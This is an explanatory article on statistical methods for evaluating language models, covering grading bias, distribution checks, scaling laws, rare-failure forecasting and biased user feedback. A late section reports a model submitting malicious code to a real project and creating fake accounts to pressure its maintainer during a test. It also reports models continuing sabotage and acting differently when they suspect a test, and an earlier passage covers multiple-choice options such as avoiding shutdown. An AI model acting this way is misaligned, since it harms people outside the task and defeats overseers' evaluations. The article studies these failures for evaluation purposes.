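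The two approaches overlap. Some of the default intervals in evalstats are Bayesian in origin, though Arawjo keeps the frequentist name for simplicity. His recommendations are mainly for one test set with one run per item, which leaves no other groups to borrow information from. For a single set of 30 questions, a tested frequentist interval is the simpler choice. A hierarchical model is more useful when there are many small families of tasks or several runs per question, as long as the analyst checks its fit and tries more than one prior.

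Neither approach helps if the scores are biased. Evaluators often have a language model grade the answers, and report that its grades agree closely with people's. Arawjo found that tests on such grades can still produce many false findings, and that for several measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", at about 0.80 to 0.90. He recommends having people grade a random subset to estimate the bias. If the model's grades for 1,000 essays average 4.2 out of 5, but average 0.3 points higher than people's on the 50 essays that people also graded, the corrected average is 3.9. The interval around the corrected average must also include the uncertainty in the 0.3-point estimate.

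## Does a good statistical fit predict good behaviour in use?

A language model can match human text on every feature an analyst checks and still give users wrong answers. It can also fail a predictive check because it makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the reference text. Whether a check's result matters to users therefore depends on what the check compares and how they will use the model.

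### Passing a check with the wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions perfectly, and someone then shuffles the answers among the questions. The collection still contains the same 1,000 texts. Its sentence lengths, word frequencies, grammar and topics are all unchanged, and so is its MAUVE score. In symbols, if a statistic $T$ ignores the prompts and the order of the answers, then for any shuffle $\pi$,

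$$T\big(y_{\pi(1)},\dots,y_{\pi(n)}\big) = T(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

On average, only one of the 1,000 questions would get its own answer back. A milder version of the fault would be harder to notice by reading samples. If only 50 questions exchanged answers, the pooled statistics would still be exactly the same, but 5% of users would get an answer to someone else's question.

A check can detect shuffling only if it keeps each answer with its prompt. Held-out likelihood does this because it scores each human answer given its own prompt. The maximum mean discrepancy can do it too, if the kernel multiplies the similarity of two prompts by the similarity of their answers. But a check on pairs can still miss a serious error that barely changes the features the check uses. For example, an answer that recommends 50 mg of a drug may have almost the same embedding as one that recommends the correct dose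 of 5 mg.

### Failing a check by being right

Suppose 90% of people answer a factual question correctly and 10% all give the same wrong answer. A model that matched them perfectly would be wrong one time in ten. A model that was right 99% of the time would be much more useful, but it would have a higher expected loss on the human answers:

$$-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47 \text{ nats}, \qquad -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

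A comparison of 1,000 answers from people with 1,000 from the better model would reject it by about nine standard errors.

The same check would reject a model that was right only 81% of the time. Both models are at a total variation distance of 0.09 from people, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than people. An analyst has to look at which answers the model gives more often than people do and decide whether that is good.

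### What should an assistant's answers resemble?

A check on an assistant needs two reference distributions, one for the prompts and one for the answers to each prompt. The prompts should resemble those users will send. The reference answers are harder to choose, and there are several candidates.

Before post-training, a language model's task is to continue ordinary web text, so that text is the natural reference for checking it. Web text is a poor reference for an assistant, because a question on a forum may be followed by a joke, an insult or another question, and a model that reproduced these replies as often as they occur would be a bad assistant.

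Human answers written for the same prompts are closer to what users want, but the result depends on who writes them. Doctors, medical students and passers-by would give different answers to a question about a rash. One could also remove mistakes first, as in the earlier example with three answers. If $A(x,y)$ is 1 when qualified judges accept answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, the filtered reference is

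$$P_A(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\,A(x,y')}.$$

Filtering keeps the proportions among the acceptable answers, which may not matter. If people prefer one good recipe for bread to another by two to one, an assistant has no particular reason to do the same. For many uses it is enough to measure how often the model $q$ gives an unacceptable answer:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - A(x,y)\big).$$

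This statistic penalises only harmful departures from human answers. It doesn't need human answers if there is another way to recognise a good answer, such as running a program's tests, so it still works when the model is better than people at the task. But like the share of adequate answers that Ilia and Aziz proposed, it can't detect a loss of variety.

A developer could instead use the ideal distribution from the post-training formula in the first section as the reference. A check against it would show whether training had achieved its objective, but not whether the reward described good answers. Judges may also disagree about which answers to contested political or moral questions are acceptable. No statistical method can determine which judges to follow, so the developer has to make that choice and should state it.

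### Does lower loss mean better performance?

Developers often use the loss of small models to predict how well larger ones will perform on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on such predictions. Some earlier researchers had found a linear trend after transforming the scores, but the re-analysis found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

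Loss can still be informative when the trend isn't linear. Scores on a task might stay at the level of guessing until the loss is quite low and then rise quickly, in which case a lower loss would never mean a lower score. But Lourie and colleagues also point to inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. In those cases, a developer who chose the model with the lower loss would get the one that does worse on the task.

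*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from 2025. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the model size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer changes.

The need for fixed data makes sense because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose arithmetic makes up 0.1% of the tokens. If a model reduced its loss on arithmetic by a full nat per token, a large improvement, its average loss would fall by only 0.001 nats. Models that learn from the same data probably acquire such skills in a similar order, so their average loss is a fair guide to their skills. Two models trained on different mixtures of data could have the same average loss but quite different skills.

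Whether a good fit predicts good performance also depends on the task. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines language models of chemical data, with 60,000 to 204 million parameters. Their pretraining loss fell steadily as the models and the data grew, but in some settings it did not predict how well they did on later tasks.

Measures that compare generated text with human text also have a mixed record. Latent perplexity matched human raters' judgments of section order, but the translations with the most human-like word frequencies were the worst, and Sorensen and colleagues' training for human variety somewhat reduced models' ability. These measures seem to predict human judgment when they measure the property people are judging, and there is little reason to expect them to predict more than that.

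### Uses that need the whole distribution

Some uses require the model's answers to have the right distribution. A simulated survey, for example, needs the right share of each answer and usually the right relationships between answers.

Suppose half of real respondents support a new road and half support a new railway, but only 20% of the road's supporters also want the railway. Then 10% of all respondents support both. If we shuffle the railway answers among the respondents, support for each project stays at 50%, but support for both rises to about 25%. Simulated respondents could therefore pass a check on each question separately and still mislead a politician who wants to know whether voters would accept both projects. The check should also cover pairs of answers from the same respondent, and the answers of any subgroup that the researcher plans to report.

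Synthetic training data, which one model generates to train another, can also fail because its proportions are wrong. Suppose a bank trains a classifier on generated customer emails. If 1% of real emails report fraud but only 0.1% of the generated ones do, 10,000 generated emails will contain about 10 reports of fraud instead of 100. Even if each email is realistic, the classifier will have too few examples of the emails that matter most.

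Rare kinds of text can disappear when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. If one in 1,000 of a model's texts is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A second model trained only on that sample would have no examples of it to learn from.

Synthetic data don't always have to resemble human text, though. A developer training a model on mathematics would rather have correct solutions than solutions with a human rate of error, and might include more hard problems than people usually write. The better test of such data is how well the trained model does on real problems.

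Someone who wants a bug fixed or a contract translated needs only one good answer. The model's distribution affects this person only through the chance of a bad answer, which a decoding rule such as majority voting can reduce. For these uses, it makes sense to check the final output instead of the ancestral samples.

### One success and consistent success

Someone who uses a model every day needs it to succeed repeatedly, and on questions that differ slightly from those in the tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

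The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five could solve every family of question variants when one success in several attempts was enough. But when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated runs and variants, they solved an average of 85.8% of families. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

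Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right 89% of the time, 16 in a row 61% of the time, and 100 in a row 5% of the time. A consistency score is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of attempts it requires. The 5% figure is the relevant one for an automated process with 100 steps that must all succeed.

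Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly because at least one of five models had failed each of them at least once in four tries. Models therefore probably fail less often on easy questions in general than they did on these. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text would learn more from the text results than from the overall score.

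### How much can a clean test rule out?

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they are very rare. Suppose a model produces no such failure in 3,000 independent samples. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.001.$$

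The test therefore does not rule out a failure rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ samples without a failure is about $3/n$. A developer using this method would need about three million samples without a failure to show that the rate is at most one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent draws from the kind of use that matters. As with repeated runs of benchmark questions, 100 answers to each of 30 prompts are not 3,000 independent samples. A limit based on the 30 prompts would be about 10%.

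The upper limit isn't a forecast, and a Bayesian forecast depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of no failures in the next million uses is $3001/1{,}003{,}001$, or about 0.3%. With a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, which puts much more weight on very low rates, the chance is about 56%. Both forecasts use the same 3,000 clean samples and differ only in the prior.

### Forecasting from the tail

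When a test finds no failures, a developer can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will usually pass a test, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

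The method studies how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability $p$ to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that far enough into the tail,

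$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts rarer than any they have tried.

As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities $p$ of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this pattern continues, each further factor of ten in the number of prompts divides it by 1.5 again. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 would have about 1.7%, far higher than any prompt in the test.

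The worst prompt isn't the only source of risk. If 100,000 users each send one prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the total risk:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low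 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One option in each question was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no tested prompt had raised the misaligned option's probability above 0.5, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average.

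The forecasts rely on stronger assumptions than the simple upper limit does. They assume that the line continues beyond the test and that ten scores are enough to estimate it. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated had up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and a real product could have many more. The analyst also needs the elicitation probabilities, which take little computation for one exact output but may take hundreds of samples per prompt for a general behaviour.

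Both methods assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. If a model fails only on prompts containing a certain phrase, and no test prompt contains anything like it, the tail of the test scores may look safe.

### When users ask different things

An analyst who applies test results to later use generally has to treat testing and later use as exchangeable, but often they aren't. Jones and colleagues note that attackers can adapt their prompts to a model, and that ordinary users find new uses as models become more capable.

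A change in the mix of prompts can greatly change a model's failure rate, even if its behaviour on each kind of prompt stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short documents and 5% of long ones. If 1% of test documents are long, its failure rate in the test is about 0.15%. If 20% of users' documents are long, its failure rate in use is about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high. An analyst who knows the mix in use can correct for this by weighting each kind of document by its share of that mix, but only for kinds that the test included.

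An analyst can test directly whether the two sets are alike by trying to tell them apart, as in the classifier two-sample tests described earlier. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to distinguish test transcripts from real deployment data. If a classifier succeeds, the analyst should find out which differences it used and whether they could affect the behaviour of interest.

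### When only some users give feedback

Data from real use can be biased because the users who rate an answer aren't a random sample of all users. People who got a bad answer may be much more likely to rate it. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to correct for this with a hierarchical model in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*.

The difficulty is that the same feedback has many possible explanations. Suppose 1,000 answers on one topic receive 60 positive and 80 negative ratings.

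| Share of answers that are good | Good answers that get a rating | Bad answers that get a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 14% | 14% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 40% |

All three explanations predict about 60 positive and 80 negative ratings, so all three would pass a posterior predictive check on the counts. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them, because there are two counts per topic and three unknowns.

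Morandi and Viswanathan simulated user feedback on a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored for quality. They counted 62.5% of the answers as good, sorted all the answers into 18 topics, and made bad answers up to ten times as likely as good ones to be rated. The table shows how well several methods estimated the true share of good answers.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
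|---|---|---|
| Raw average of ratings | 26% | – |
| Good and bad answers equally likely to get ratings within a topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Separate rating rates, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate rating rates, informative priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

The second method's estimate was wrong by 26 percentage points, and its narrow interval excluded the true value. Yet its score for predicting the observed feedback was almost the same as the best method's (−134.7 compared with −133.6), so fit to the ratings hardly distinguished a badly wrong estimate from a fairly good one.

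The informative priors made the difference. Under these priors, about 7% of good answers receive a rating, and bad answers are about 2.5 times as likely to receive one. To estimate such figures from its own feedback counts, as Morandi and Viswanathan say it could, a company would also have to assume something about the share of good answers. The counts alone can't determine the figures, as the example with three explanations shows.

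The simulation also favoured these priors, because it drew the rating rates for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, whose average is exactly 7%. When bad answers were no more likely to get ratings than good ones, the method was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5. Over 50 repeats of the main simulation, the method's 95% intervals always contained the true share but were typically 40 points wide.

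A simpler option for a company with access to its own logs is to pick 400 answers at random and have people grade them. The 95% interval would be less than 10 points wide, and the company wouldn't have to assume anything about who clicks on ratings. The main obstacles are the cost of grading and, for private conversations, permission to read them.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

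*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind that post, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all of which Anthropic released after Mythos 5.

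Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit this large apparent improvement to better alignment (how well a model respects its intended limits), because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, it will attack in only 1% of them, but it will still attack in 10% of runs in real use, where it suspects nothing.

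Comparing suspicious with unsuspicious runs would help only a little, because the runs differ in other ways too and a model may not write down everything that influences it. In another set of tests, models continued work where sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI similarly advises caution about these results because models are increasingly aware of tests and the tests' coverage is limited.

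Recognising a simulation can also bias a test in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave more carefully if it thought the targets were real, in which case the 32% is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

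In another experiment, the researchers restarted the original task with edited notes that gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. When they asked it directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A questionnaire about harmful actions would have made this model's behaviour during a long task look far better than it was.

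### Choosing a statistic from the losses that matter

An analyst who knows what a model is for can start from the cost of its errors. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss to the user when the model answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The quantity to estimate is the average loss in use:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{use}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\,L(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of answers that users receive, after post-training and with the decoding rule applied. The natural test statistic is the average loss over a sample of those answers.

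Suppose two models summarise medical records. Leaving out a drug allergy has a loss of 100, and a clumsy sentence has a loss of 1. The first model omits an allergy in 0.1% of summaries and writes clumsily in 20%, so its average loss is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. The second omits an allergy in 1% and writes clumsily in 2%, so its average loss is $1 + 0.02 = 1.02$. The second model would do better on a check of style or a count of faulty summaries, but the first would be better for patients, with less than a third of the average loss.

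The loss also determines how large the test must be. A thousand summaries would contain about 200 clumsy ones from the first model, but on average only one with a missing allergy, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. It would be more efficient to test separately on records that mention an allergy, then weight the results by how common such records are.

For a simulated survey, the loss might be the squared error in the figures the researcher will publish, including differences between groups. For synthetic training data, it is the trained model's error on real data. In both cases the loss depends on the whole collection of outputs, so grading answers one at a time cannot replace checking the distribution.

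The reference value for the loss should also come from the intended use. If doctors' own summaries of the same records have an average loss of 0.5, then the model's 0.3 is an improvement, even if a classifier could easily tell its summaries from theirs. A posterior for the difference in average loss would show how sure we can be of that improvement.

A list of losses covers only the errors that someone thought of in advance. General comparisons with human text can reveal others. For instance, if they showed that a model's summaries rarely mention uncertainty, a doctor could judge whether that might harm patients. If so, the analyst could add this omission to the loss and measure it on new records.
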